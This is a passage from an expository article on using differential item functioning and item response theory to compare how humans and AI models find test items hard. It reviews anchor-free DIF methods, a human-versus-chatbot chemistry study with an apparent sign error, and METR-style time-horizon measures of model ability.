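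A measure of ability that is separate from the test could reveal bias even if every item were biased. *Checking Equity* describes a Massachusetts study of six science items that experts had picked out as possibly unfair. The researchers interviewed fifth graders to find out whether they understood the science. On five of the items, children from low-income households and children still learning English were more likely to answer wrongly, even when the interviews showed that they understood the content.

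### Tests that need no known anchors

Without a separate measure, the analyst needs an assumption about how DIF is distributed. The method of Chen and colleagues assumes, roughly, that most items have none. Among all the versions that fit equally well, it chooses the one with the smallest total amount of DIF. If γⱼ is the DIF effect on item j in log-odds and aⱼ is the item's discrimination, it finds the shift c that minimizes

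Σ|γⱼ − aⱼc|

If all items discriminate equally, this makes the median difference in difficulty zero. In the example, it selects the second row, with a total of 4. Giving both sets the same average makes the mean difference zero instead, so one extreme item can make all the others appear to have DIF.

The procedure fits the 2PL equation to both groups, using any one item as a temporary anchor. It then applies the best shift, which removes the effect of choosing that item. To get p-values, it randomly varies the estimates thousands of times according to their uncertainty and repeats the shift each time.

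Other methods also select anchors using the data. One is the repeated refinement described above, but Chen and colleagues point out that its result can depend on the starting set. Its p-values also don't account for the anchors being chosen from the same data. Another method, the LASSO, adds a penalty for DIF when fitting the equation, which sets small effects to exactly zero. It was about as accurate as the new method when DIF was large, but it doesn't provide valid p-values, and its results can depend on the strength of the penalty.

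If all items discriminate equally, the minimum-DIF rule finds the right alignment whenever more than half of the items have no DIF. If the most discriminating item has twice the discrimination of the least discriminating one, the guarantee requires more than two thirds of the items to have no DIF. The rule can still work with fewer DIF-free items if some of the DIF items favour one group and some favour the other.

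This method fails when most items have similar DIF in the same direction. Suppose six of ten items are one unit harder for models and the other four have no DIF. The absolute DIF values sum to 6 under the true alignment, but shifting the scale by one unit reduces the sum to 4. The method would then report no DIF for the six items that have it and report the other four as easier for models.

Chen and colleagues justify the assumption on the grounds that exam developers expect to find a few faulty items, which experts can then revise or remove. The assumption is harder to justify when comparing people with models, because their difficulty orderings may differ across much of a test. Analysts should therefore try several sets of anchors and report which items are flagged under all of them.

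### An anchor choice in practice

The same problem arises when models answer a benchmark in two languages. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested about 100 models with fewer than 20 billion parameters on two translated benchmarks. They used MGSM, a set of 250 arithmetic problems, in 11 languages, and 400 questions from Global MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects, in seven languages. Each group is the same set of models answering in a different language, with English as the reference.

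The researchers fitted the Rasch equation separately for each language and calculated how much each item's difficulty rank varied across languages. On MGSM, the standard deviation of an item's rank averaged 48.5 places; random ranks would give about 70. They chose the 63 items whose ranks varied least, a quarter of the total, as anchors and tested the other 187 for DIF relative to English, using the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

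On average, 48% of the tested MGSM items had significant DIF, ranging from 34% to 63% across languages. The rate for Global MMLU was 32%, but this average depends heavily on Swahili:

| Language | Tested items with DIF | Average absolute shift in difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 21% | 1.05 |
| French | 22% | 1.12 |
| German | 25% | 1.33 |
| Chinese | 26% | 1.42 |
| Japanese | 27% | 1.41 |
| Swahili | 69% | 2.67 |

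The average shifts probably overstate the real changes, because random error alone makes the average absolute difference larger than zero. If 100 models each had a 95% chance of solving an item in either language, and the two sets of answers were independent, random error would produce an average absolute difference of about 0.5.

Choosing anchors by their stability is sensible, but it has weaknesses. The researchers used the same answers to select the anchors and to test the remaining items, so some anchors may have looked stable by luck. Very easy and very hard items may also keep similar ranks because they have little room to move in one direction. Their difficulty estimates are also the least precise. Items that all become harder together keep their order, so a stable rank doesn't mean that an item's difficulty is unchanged.

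Dhar and colleagues show that items shift by different amounts, and conclude that the instability belongs to particular items rather than to a whole language, so retranslating or removing those items could fix it. But the test could not have detected a shift shared by all items, because the anchors would have shifted too and the analysis would have treated the change as lower ability in that language. They also call matching on ability "ill-defined" here, because the language affects how well models perform overall.

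Swahili is also a difficult case for methods that assume most items have no DIF. If a quarter of the questions are anchors, the 69% of tested questions with DIF make up about 52% of the whole set. Chen and colleagues' method would then not be guaranteed to find the right alignment, though it might still succeed if the shifts ran in both directions.

### False flags from ability gaps and mixed skills

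Large differences in ability between the groups can make an item appear to have DIF when it has none. One cause is that test scores are noisy. Suppose people have an average ability of 0 and models an average of 2, and real ability accounts for 80% of the variance in scores within each group. If a person and a model both score 1, the best estimates of their abilities are 0.8 and 1.2, because each estimate moves toward the group's own average. Matching them on score therefore pairs the person with a model estimated to be 0.4 units abler.

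If the matching score excludes the item, this gap makes an item with discrimination 1 look about 0.4 log-odds units easier for models. For an item with discrimination 2, the bias is about 0.8, or 1.9 on the delta scale, which is enough to put the item in category C in a large sample. Longer tests reduce the problem because their scores are less noisy.

The Rasch equation also produces false flags when items differ in discrimination. For the earlier pair of items with discriminations of 2 and 0.5, a Rasch fit would make the steeper item 1.5 units harder than the other in the weaker group and 1.5 units easier in the stronger one. An analyst comparing the two groups would report a relative shift of 3 units, although neither item has DIF.

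This may have inflated the flags in the cross-lingual study. The 2PL equation fitted better than the Rasch equation in every combination of language and subject, so the items probably differ in discrimination. If the models were much weaker in Swahili than in English, some of the Swahili flags could come from that gap. Dhar and colleagues tested only difficulty because discrimination varied too much across languages to supply stable anchors.

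A test that measures several skills can produce false flags even if people and models have the same average total score. Imagine ten items that require recalling facts and ten that require reasoning, all equally difficult. A person who scores 12 might get six of each right, while a model with the same total gets nine recall items and three reasoning items right. People's odds of success are then one sixth of the models' on a recall item and 3.5 times the models' on a reasoning item. With enough test takers, all 20 items would fall into category C.

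The flags reflect a real difference in skills, but they don't mean that any item is faulty. According to *Checking Equity*, DIF arises when an item draws on an ability besides the one the test is meant to measure, and the groups differ in that ability. Here, the total score mixes two abilities, so it can't match people and models on both. The analyst can score recall and reasoning separately, then match people and models on the recall score for recall items and on the reasoning score for reasoning items. Any item still flagged is more likely to have a problem with its wording, format or answer key.

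## What DIF analysis has found between people and chatbots

In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) describe their study as the first to use DIF analysis on chatbots' test answers. They wanted to know which exam questions students could most easily answer with a chatbot, and what makes a question unusually easy or hard for a chatbot. They used people as the reference group and chatbots as the focal group.

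The study used two multiple-choice tests, both with figures and formulas. One was a 22-item chemistry test that 931 high school students took while preparing for their final exam. The other was the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam, which more than 4,800 people took.

The six chatbots were an older and a newer version from each of three companies: GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro from Google, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. The researchers attached each test as a PDF, asked for a list of final answers, and repeated this 20 times per chatbot in separate sessions. They counted skipped items as wrong. They then reduced the larger group to about ten people for each chatbot run.

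On the chemistry test, students answered 71% of items correctly on average and chatbots 76%. Although these averages are similar, the two groups' difficulty orderings are almost unrelated. Across the 22 published pairs of success rates, Pearson's correlation is about −0.07 and Spearman's about 0.05. The approximate 95% interval for Pearson's runs from −0.48 to 0.36, which is consistent with weak agreement but not with close agreement.

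### How many items the two methods flagged

The researchers matched people and chatbots on the number of other items they got right, and dropped people whose scores fell outside the chatbots' range. They used up to four score bands for the Mantel-Haenszel test and flagged an item if the result was significant at the 5% level and the odds ratio was at least 1.5 in either direction.

The logistic regression flagged an item if the group term or the interaction was significant and adding both terms raised McFadden's R² by at least 0.035. McFadden's R² measures how much better an equation fits than one that gives everybody the same chance of success.

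| Test | Method | Flagged as favoring chatbots | Flagged as favoring people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, 22 items | Mantel-Haenszel | 8 | 9 |
| Chemistry, 22 items | Logistic regression | 4 | 6 |
| Entrance exam, 40 items | Mantel-Haenszel | 15 | 14 |
| Entrance exam, 40 items | Logistic regression | 6 | 4 |

Mantel-Haenszel flagged 46 items in all, and logistic regression flagged 20 of these and no others. Much of this gap probably comes from the methods' different thresholds. Suppose half of the students solve an item and there are ten students for each chatbot run. If we ignore the adjustment for ability, the chatbots would have to solve the item about 86% of the time to raise McFadden's R² by 0.035. That is an odds ratio of about 6, four times the minimum for Mantel-Haenszel.

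### A probable sign error

The two methods give opposite directions of DIF for all 20 items that both flagged. The table shows the ten chemistry items among them.

| Item | Students correct | Chatbots correct | Favored group, logistic regression | Favored group, Mantel-Haenszel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 56.3% | 86.5% | Chatbots | Students |
| 16 | 42.9% | 91.7% | Chatbots | Students |
| 17 | 48.4% | 97.9% | Chatbots | Students |
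| 19 | 37.4% | 80.2% | Chatbots | Students |
| 5 | 92.1% | 80.2% | Students | Chatbots |
| 6 | 91.8% | 47.9% | Students | Chatbots |
| 7 | 96.8% | 66.7% | Students | Chatbots |
| 14 | 82.7% | 45.8% | Students | Chatbots |
| 15 | 78.3% | 36.5% | Students | Chatbots |
| 22 | 65.8% | 24.0% | Students | Chatbots |

The two methods disagree on the direction of DIF for all 20 items, which is the pattern that reversed labels in one method would produce. If the two directions were unrelated, the chance of 20 disagreements out of 20 would be about one in a million. Zeinfeld and colleagues treat the disagreement as a sign that one of the methods is unreliable, but noise would make the methods agree on some items and disagree on others.

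The Mantel-Haenszel labels appear to be the reversed ones, because all 17 of that method's chemistry labels contradict the raw success rates. These include the labels for seven items that logistic regression did not flag. The eight items labeled as favoring chatbots are the only ones of the 17 on which chatbots did worse than students.

Matching on ability can reverse a raw difference, and the researchers cite items 6 and 7 as examples. A reversal is very unlikely for item 16 because the groups' average scores are so close. Only 43% of all students got the item right, but for it to favor students, those with the same scores as the chatbots would have to beat the chatbots' 92%.

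This is an inference from the published tables, and confirming it would require rerunning the analysis. The evidence is weaker for the entrance exam because the paper gives no success rates for individual items. If the inference is right, the two methods agree on the direction of all 20 items.

Such a reversal is easy to make. The researchers used the difMH function in the statistical language R. The user has to name the focal group, according to R Documentation's *Mantel-Haenszel DIF method*, and naming people instead of chatbots would invert every odds ratio. Even a tutorial, Briggs's *Differential Item Functioning*, is inconsistent about the direction. It compares female students, the focal group, with male students on a mathematics test. It first defines an odds ratio above 1 as favoring female students, then interprets a ratio of 0.83 as favoring them. The data fit the second interpretation.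 On an item with a ratio of 1.86, 28% of male students answered correctly, compared with 16% of female students.

Researchers can catch this kind of mistake by comparing the largest DIF effects with the raw success rates, or by running the code on simulated data where they know which group has the advantage.

### The placebo runs

To see how often each method flags items by mistake, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with 60 randomly chosen people and repeated the analysis 50 times for each test. Any flag in these runs is false, because both groups come from the same population. The runs couldn't have revealed reversed labels, because the researchers counted only how often each item was flagged.

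They conclude that Mantel-Haenszel has a high false positive rate, but their published counts don't support this. Over the 50 runs, it produced 67 false flags on the entrance exam and 28 on the chemistry test, or 3.4% and 2.5% of all checks. Both rates are below the 5% that the significance level allows. The worst items had five false flags each, but at this rate we would expect about one of the 40 items to reach five by chance.

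Logistic regression produced no false flags on the entrance exam. On the chemistry test it produced 31 to 40, slightly more than Mantel-Haenszel did. Most were for items 5, 9 and 10, which it flagged in 8 to 11 runs each.

Students' success on those three items barely correlated with their performance on the rest of the test (0.11, 0.08 and 0.04). The researchers therefore recommend using logistic regression only on items whose correlation with the rest of the test is at least 0.20, a common standard for an acceptable exam question. This rule removes item 5 from the flagged chemistry items.

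The rule is sensible, but the researchers derived it from three items on one test, so it needs checking on others. Items 5 to 10 were also the six easiest for students and the only ones that logistic regression falsely flagged more than once. Part of the problem may therefore be that there were few wrong answers to analyze.

The placebo groups also differed from the chatbot group in that each contained 60 separate people, while the chatbot group contained six models run 20 times each. If runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.8, as in the earlier example, the 120 runs would be equivalent to only about seven independent test takers. A stricter placebo would choose six students at random and copy each one's answers 20 times, with small random changes. On an item that half of all students solve, there is a 22% chance that at least five of the six would all be right or all be wrong, which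 could easily look like DIF.

The largest effects would probably remain after this test. If six students each had a 48% chance of solving item 17, all six would solve it only about 1% of the time. The flags are also stronger evidence about these six chatbots than about chatbots in general.

### What the flagged chemistry items had in common

Two chemistry experts reviewed the items that logistic regression had flagged, first separately and then together. One of them leads the team that analyzes Israel's national chemistry exam each year.

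The experts concluded that chatbots did well when an item required applying formal rules and avoiding a common misconception. Item 12 tests whether students wrongly think table salt is made of atoms instead of ions. Item 17 concerns the change in mass during a reaction, and students can err by considering only the original metal instead of everything involved. Item 19 requires working out which substances gain and lose electrons. In item 16, the test taker must track the amount of dissolved substance, the volume and the concentration through several steps.

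Students did relatively well on items with diagrams, subtle wording or long calculations. Items 6 and 7 use pictures of particles in a solution, some of which leave out the water molecules, a convention students know from class. In item 14, the test taker has to notice that a volume of 25 liters per mole applies only to the gases, then convert a volume into moles and the moles into a mass. Item 15 includes the phrase "the volumes were measured under the same conditions", which implies that equal volumes contain equal numbers of molecules.

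These explanations are plausible, but the study doesn't test them. The experts knew which group each item favored and didn't examine the unflagged items. If many of those also contain diagrams, diagrams alone can't explain items 6 and 7. Long calculations are an even less certain cause, because item 16 also has several steps and chatbots did very well on it. The experts also suggest that mistakes in item 14 can carry over into item 15, so the two items may not be independent evidence.

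The testing procedure could have caused some of the failures. The researchers asked for final answers only, which may have discouraged some chatbots from working through the calculations step by step. Problems reading images from a PDF could also look like difficulty understanding chemistry diagrams.

The published success rates combine older and newer chatbots, whose scores form two separate clusters. Chatbots solved items 6, 11 and 14 about half the time, which could mean that the three newer models always succeeded and the three older ones always failed. In that case, the items would be hard only for models that are now out of date. The researchers repeated the analysis with only the older versions to check the method, but they did not publish separate success rates for the two generations.

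They also warn that the newer models may have seen the test items in training. Memorized answers would make those items look as if they favored chatbots.

The study leaves two large differences unexplained. Item 22 had the chatbots' lowest success rate, 24%, but the published expert analysis doesn't discuss it. Every chatbot run answered item 20 correctly, compared with only 55% of students, yet neither method flagged it, possibly because the chatbots gave no wrong answers. That makes the odds ratio zero and its logarithm infinite, so the software may have failed to return a usable result. Researchers should check such items by hand.

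Across the two tests, the logistic regression flagged ten items that favored people and ten that favored chatbots. The flags show only relative strengths within each test, so the equal counts don't mean that the two groups have equal numbers of strengths.

### Testing possible causes

Briggs explains that DIF analysis has two stages, detecting DIF and then explaining it, and that the second often involves expert review. Experts can suggest why an item favors one group, and researchers can test the suggestion by changing one feature of the item and giving both versions to people and models.

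A researcher could test whether the diagram in item 6 caused the chatbots' failures, for example, by replacing it with a written description. On the original item, the log-odds of success were 2.42 for students and −0.08 for chatbots, a gap of 2.50. If 90% of students and 80% of chatbots solved the written version, the log-odds would be 2.20 and 1.39, and the gap would shrink to 0.81. The diagram would account for about two thirds of the original gap. If both groups' log-odds instead rose by the same amount, the diagram would make the item harder for both groups but would not explain the DIF.

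Each student should be randomly assigned one version, so that nobody benefits from seeing the item twice. The person writing the description should not know the answer, to avoid giving it away. A description can also help students solve the item by telling them what to look at, so a second experiment might use a clearer image instead.

The same approach works for the other suggested causes:

- **Wording:** State the implied information directly. In item 15, this could mean adding that equal volumes contain equal numbers of molecules.
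- **Long calculations:** Supply the result of an earlier step, or divide the item into separate questions.
- **Memorization:** Write new items that test the same skill with different numbers and situations. If chatbots do much worse on the new items but students do equally well, memorization is a likely explanation. The students' results are essential, because the new items might simply be harder.

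Simulated people can't replace real ones in these experiments. *Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas* had four models answer a depression questionnaire as people from different demographic groups. The answers showed DIF between men and women, but the patterns differed from those in human data.

### Relating DIF to what items demand

Experiments on individual items are slow. With hundreds of items, a researcher can instead rate each one on several features and test which features predict the difference between people and models:

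dⱼ = β₀ + β₁xⱼ₁ + β₂xⱼ₂ + … + eⱼ

Here dⱼ is item j's difficulty for models minus its difficulty for people, each x is a rating of one feature, and eⱼ is the part of dⱼ the features don't explain. If β₁ is 0.6 and the first feature is spatial reasoning, each extra level of spatial reasoning makes an item 0.6 units harder for models relative to people, with the other ratings held constant.

This regression largely avoids the anchor problem. With Rasch difficulties, the choice of anchors affects only the intercept β₀, so a researcher can still learn from the slopes which features favor people or models.

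*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* provides ratings that could serve this purpose. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 scales for what an item demands of the test taker. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the item is and how much work it involves. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more, with three example items for every level. A puzzle about where someone will look for an object that was moved in their absence might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

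GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 text-only items from 20 benchmarks. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample of items and then agreed on levels. GPT-4o's agreement with those levels averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

The researchers then tested 15 models on the items. They defined a model's ability on each scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, using only items that were no more demanding on any other scale. Llama 3.1 405B's ability in natural science knowledge was 4.3. Unlike an IRT estimate, this number doesn't depend on which other models are in the study. The approach resembles an older form of IRT, the linear logistic test model, which predicts an item's difficulty from its features.

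The ratings predicted which items a model would solve, even on unfamiliar tests. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues scored these predictions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Information used for prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings and the chance of guessing | 0.84 | 0.81 |
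| Numerical summaries of the item's words | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Full text, read by a specially trained Llama model | 0.84 | 0.79 |

On entirely new benchmarks, the figure for demand ratings fell to 0.75. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a later summary of the work, reports an accuracy of about 88% for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. These two models had AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks, so the 88% may be an AUROC described as accuracy.

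These results show that the ratings capture much of what makes items hard for models. But the study had no human test takers, so it can't show whether the same demands affect people more or less than models. To explain DIF, a researcher would have to apply the scales to items that both people and models had answered.

Some causes would still be hard to separate because items that require forming new concepts also tend to require logical reasoning, and two correlations between scales are above 0.8. Few items make high demands on spatial reasoning or understanding minds, so estimates for those features would be imprecise. A 22-item test like the chemistry one is far too small for 18 features, and the text-only scales can't measure the difficulty of reading its diagrams.

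The slopes may also differ between models. Knowledge scores in the study depended mainly on a model's size, while models trained to reason step by step did better at logic, mathematics and identifying relevant information. Pooling several generations of models, as in the chemistry study, could average out these differences.

The unusualness scale is a quick check for memorization. If models have their largest advantage on familiar-looking items, even after controlling for other demands, they may be recalling answers. But the ratings are only GPT-4o's estimates of how likely an item is to have appeared elsewhere, so newly written items would give stronger evidence.

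Researchers can also derive features with a language model or calculate them with a program. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult* (2026) used Claude Opus 5 to derive guidelines about what makes medical exam questions hard for people, then had 12 models judge difficulty with and without them. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) used calculated features, such as an answer's length and its word overlap with a reference answer. Both kinds of features can reveal associations, but changing a feature in an experiment is a better test of cause.

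### Differences in judging tasks

People and models can also differ in what they find hard to judge. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model ratings of 1,600 summaries of news articles. Eight people and 17 models had rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, relevance, fluency and consistency (whether the article supports the summary's claims). The models were fairly small, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters.

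The ratings have no right answer, so the researchers couldn't define difficulty as the chance of success. They used an extension of the Rasch equation to predict each rating from the summary's overall quality, the rater's strictness and how hard it is to score highly on the criterion. For each summary and criterion, they then averaged the distance between the actual and predicted ratings. They counted a judgment as hard for people if this distance was above the median for people, and did the same for models.

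| Criterion | Hard for people | Hard for models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

By definition, about half of all judgments are hard for each group, so the table shows only where the harder half is concentrated. The 74.7% figure for consistency is therefore not the models' error rate. Ratings were least predictable on consistency for models and on coherence for people. Cong and colleagues suggest that checking facts against an article is particularly hard for models, and that people may apply varied standards to coherence.

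The two groups' estimates of summary quality correlated at 0.37, but their hardness values correlated at only 0.15. The rank correlation between the three human experts and the seven models with at least 7 billion parameters was 0.69 for quality and 0.09 for hardness. Measurement error may explain part of the low agreement on hardness, because an average distance based on three or eight people is probably very noisy. The contrast between criteria is better supported, since each percentage comes from 1,600 judgments and the gap for consistency was slightly larger in the comparison with experts.

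The researchers also tried to use features of the text to predict which judgments would be easy for people and hard for models. Their AUROC was 0.63, modestly better than guessing. For consistency judgments, the most useful features included the number of digits and negations, which fits the idea that models struggle to check details. A direct test would add or remove such details from otherwise identical summaries and have people and models rate them again.

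## Tying model difficulty to human working time

IRT difficulties have no natural unit, so researchers have tried to express a task's difficulty for models as the time a person needs to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the best-known measure of this kind, METR's time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people need to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

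### The time horizon as an IRT equation

Kwa and colleagues timed people on most of 170 software and research tasks and estimated the times for the rest. They ran each model about eight times per task and fitted a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the task's human time, h is the model's time horizon and β is the slope. This is the 2PL equation with log h as ability and log t as difficulty, except that it has a slope for each model instead of a discrimination for each item. The difficulties come from human working times instead of the models' answers, so METR can fit each model separately, and adding a new one leaves earlier results unchanged.

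METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of about 0.6 on these tasks. A model with that slope and a 50% horizon of one hour would have a 77% chance of success on a 15-minute task, 35% on a two-hour task and 14% on an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon would be about 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues similarly found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

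The equation assumes that difficulty for models rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, so going from one minute to two adds as much difficulty as going from four hours to eight. The main early evidence was that log human time accounted for about 80% of the variation between tasks in the models' average success rate (R² of about 0.8).

R² is this high partly because the tasks took people anywhere from about a second to many hours. If the times had been half as spread out on the log scale, with the same scatter around the line, R² would have been 0.5.

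### Whose working time

METR timed skilled contractors who were new to each project. On a few real issues from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the code's maintainers, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times. One issue took a maintainer about five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes, and three models failed it in about 30 attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore compares a horizon to the work of a new hire or an outside contractor, who lacks the context that experienced staff have.

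Because METR averages only the successful attempts, a task that most people fail and a few solve quickly is assigned a short completion time. This matters most for the longest tasks, where people often failed more than half the time. The contractors' 50% horizon was only about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider that figure too low because the payment scheme rewarded people for giving up early.

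The timings are also noisy. In a March note on modeling assumptions, METR (2026) estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the expert estimates used where timings are missing are within a factor of four. The choice of average matters less. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) says that the arithmetic mean would make the times about 25% longer than the geometric mean it uses.

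### Estimating difficulty from the models' results

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) tested the straight line by estimating difficulty without human times. It fitted the 2PL equation to models' successes and failures on METR's 170 tasks and four other benchmarks, then compared the estimated difficulties of METR's tasks with their human times. R² was 0.81, and each additional unit of difficulty multiplied the predicted human time by 2.26.

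A tenfold rise in predicted time therefore corresponds to ln(10)/ln(2.26), or about 2.8 units of difficulty. This is how much harder a task must be for models before we would expect it to take people ten times as long. In the other direction, tasks that take people ten times as long are on average only 2.8 × 0.81, or about 2.3 units, harder for models, because human time predicts difficulty imperfectly.

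Only 14 of the many systems in the study had results on METR's tasks, and the newest was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. The R² of 0.81 is therefore based on how hard the tasks were for those 14 models.

The fit also suggests that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for models. METR's tasks had an average discrimination of 3.92. At that value, a drop in difficulty of 0.35 units raises a model's chance of success from 50% to 80%. If difficulty depended only on human time, a task would have to be about 25% shorter to produce that rise. On METR's curves, it has to be about 80% shorter. Some of this gap arises because Liu and colleagues counted a task as solved if at least half of a model's runs succeeded, which makes the curves for individual tasks steeper. But much of it probably arises because a curve plotted against time averages over tasks that take people equally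 long but differ in difficulty for models.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the scale transfers by predicting human times on benchmarks they had not used for calibration. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues with rough time labels, the predicted times rose with the labels. The results were weaker on Cybench, a set of security challenges where the human time for each is the time until someone first solved it in competition. R² was only 0.45, although 92.3% of the predictions were within a factor of two.

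These two figures are compatible if the tasks vary little in human time. If every task took between 20 and 80 minutes, predicting 40 minutes for all of them would always be within a factor of two, but it wouldn't distinguish short tasks from long ones. Liu and colleagues also left out every Cybench task that no model solved, because such tasks have no reliable IRT difficulty. This was reasonable, but it means the test doesn't cover tasks that are too hard for the models, where predictions of human time would be most useful. Any METR task that all 14 models failed also lacks a reliable IRT difficulty.

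Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that difficulty should be linear in the logarithm of human time. IRT measures ability in log-odds, so if capability grows exponentially, ability should rise linearly with release date. METR found that time horizons grow exponentially, so the logarithm of the horizon also rises linearly with release date. Ability must then be linear in log human time, and so must difficulty, which is on the same scale as ability.

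This argument is partly circular, because METR assumed the straight line when it calculated those horizons. The comparison of estimated difficulties with human times is better evidence. I also give limited weight to Liu and colleagues' finding that horizons double about every six months, close to METR's seven, because they use METR's timings to express their scale in hours and minutes, although they describe the finding as independent support.

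### A nearly flat stretch

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian allowed the line to bend. They used METR's newer set of 228 tasks, with results from 26 models, and an equation that can be written as

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a(θ − b)

b = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

The first line is a Rasch-type equation with the same slope for every model and task. The second uses human time to explain each task's difficulty, which makes this an explanatory IRT equation. The function f is a smooth curve that can be nonlinear but never decreases. The family effect lets related tasks share extra difficulty, and the task effect lets a single task be harder or easier than expected from its human time. Another term, omitted here, accounts for the strong agreement between repeated runs.

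The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human working time, so average difficulty for models hardly changes over this 15-fold range. Elsewhere, the curve is close to straight.

Equal growth in a model's horizon can therefore reflect unequal gains in ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that average difficulty is 0 for 3-minute tasks, 0.3 for 30-minute tasks and 2.3 for 5-hour tasks. A model's ability must rise by 0.3 units to move its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes, and by another 2 units to reach 5 hours. Both are tenfold increases in horizon, so they look equally large on METR's plot.

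One possible cause of the flat stretch is overhead. Kwa and colleagues reviewed 50 recordings and found that, on tasks lasting 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Models read quickly, so this part of human time may have little to do with how hard the task is for a model.

Nguyen and Fithian checked the bend with cross-validation, fitting their equations to about four fifths of the task families and predicting results on the rest. Both the version above and a simpler one without the family and task effects predicted better on average than the straight line on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual models the difference was within the margin of error. For the strongest models, the straight and bent versions gave almost the same success curves.

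The straight-line version in this comparison already improved on METR's original method, which gives each model its own slope. With separate slopes, a model's estimated horizon can fall when its results improve. METR's March note gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours, because removing failures on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper. Among the methods METR tried, a single slope for all models gave the best predictions on unseen task families.

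### Why the ability estimates still match METR's plot

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted their ability estimates directly, after shifting and stretching the scale to fit METR's. The result almost reproduced METR's time-horizon plot, with an R² of 0.996. Surprisingly, their own time horizons matched METR's plot less well.

In the straight-line equation with a shared slope, the logarithm of the horizon is ability in different units. In the bent version, the researchers convert ability into time through f, so the flat stretch changes the resulting horizon. It barely affects the ability estimates, because they depend on a model's performance on all 228 tasks and the flat stretch covers only part of that range. METR's plot therefore gives a good picture of relative ability, even where the labels in minutes are misleading. If the curve bent much more, the plot would no longer match relative ability.

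Nguyen and Fithian propose two plots for checking a time scale. The first shows each task's estimated difficulty against its human time, with the curve f drawn through the points. A reference line shows how steep the relationship would be if human time accounted for half the variation in difficulty. On METR's tasks, the curve is steep enough overall, but not between 2 and 30 minutes.

This plot can make human time look more predictive than it is. Each difficulty estimate combines the models' results on a task with the value that f predicts for a task of that length, which pulls the point toward the curve. The pull should be strongest for tasks that nearly all models solved or nearly all failed.

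The second plot shows each model's predicted success on tasks of seven lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, against the model's release date. If the seven curves are far apart, human time predicts success well. If the gaps between them are uneven, multiplying human time by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty. The curves for 4-minute and 15-minute tasks are close together, so a model usually does about as well on one length as on the other.

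### Why longer tasks tend to be harder

A longer task usually has more steps, and one uncorrected mistake can spoil the result. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that a model's risk of failure might be the same for every minute of human work. The success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, and each model would have a half-life. Later fits showed the success rate falling more slowly than exponentially on long tasks, and Ord concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on.

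Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such curves can't support this conclusion, because they can also arise when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has a half-life of 15 minutes on half of the tasks and 4 hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 73% on 15-minute tasks and 25% on 4-hour tasks. A single constant risk that gave 73% at 15 minutes would give less than 1% at 4 hours, so the risk seems to decline even though it is constant within every task.

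Zhao tested two open models on generated problems, each in a shorter and a longer version. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt appeared to be the largest cause. At least on these artificial problems, lengthening a task can therefore make each step harder as well as adding steps.

### Where time predicts success poorly

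Some activities take longer without involving more steps. In METR's 2025 comparison of domains, the length of a video barely predicted whether models answered questions about it correctly. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from these scores would put its 50% horizon at more than 1,000 minutes of video.

Nguyen and Fithian cite this as a case where human time predicts success poorly, but METR had no data on how long people needed to answer the questions. A person can skip through an hour-long video and answer in a few minutes. The finding shows that video length is a poor substitute for human working time, which might predict success better. The same caution applies to SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, where a job's price did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

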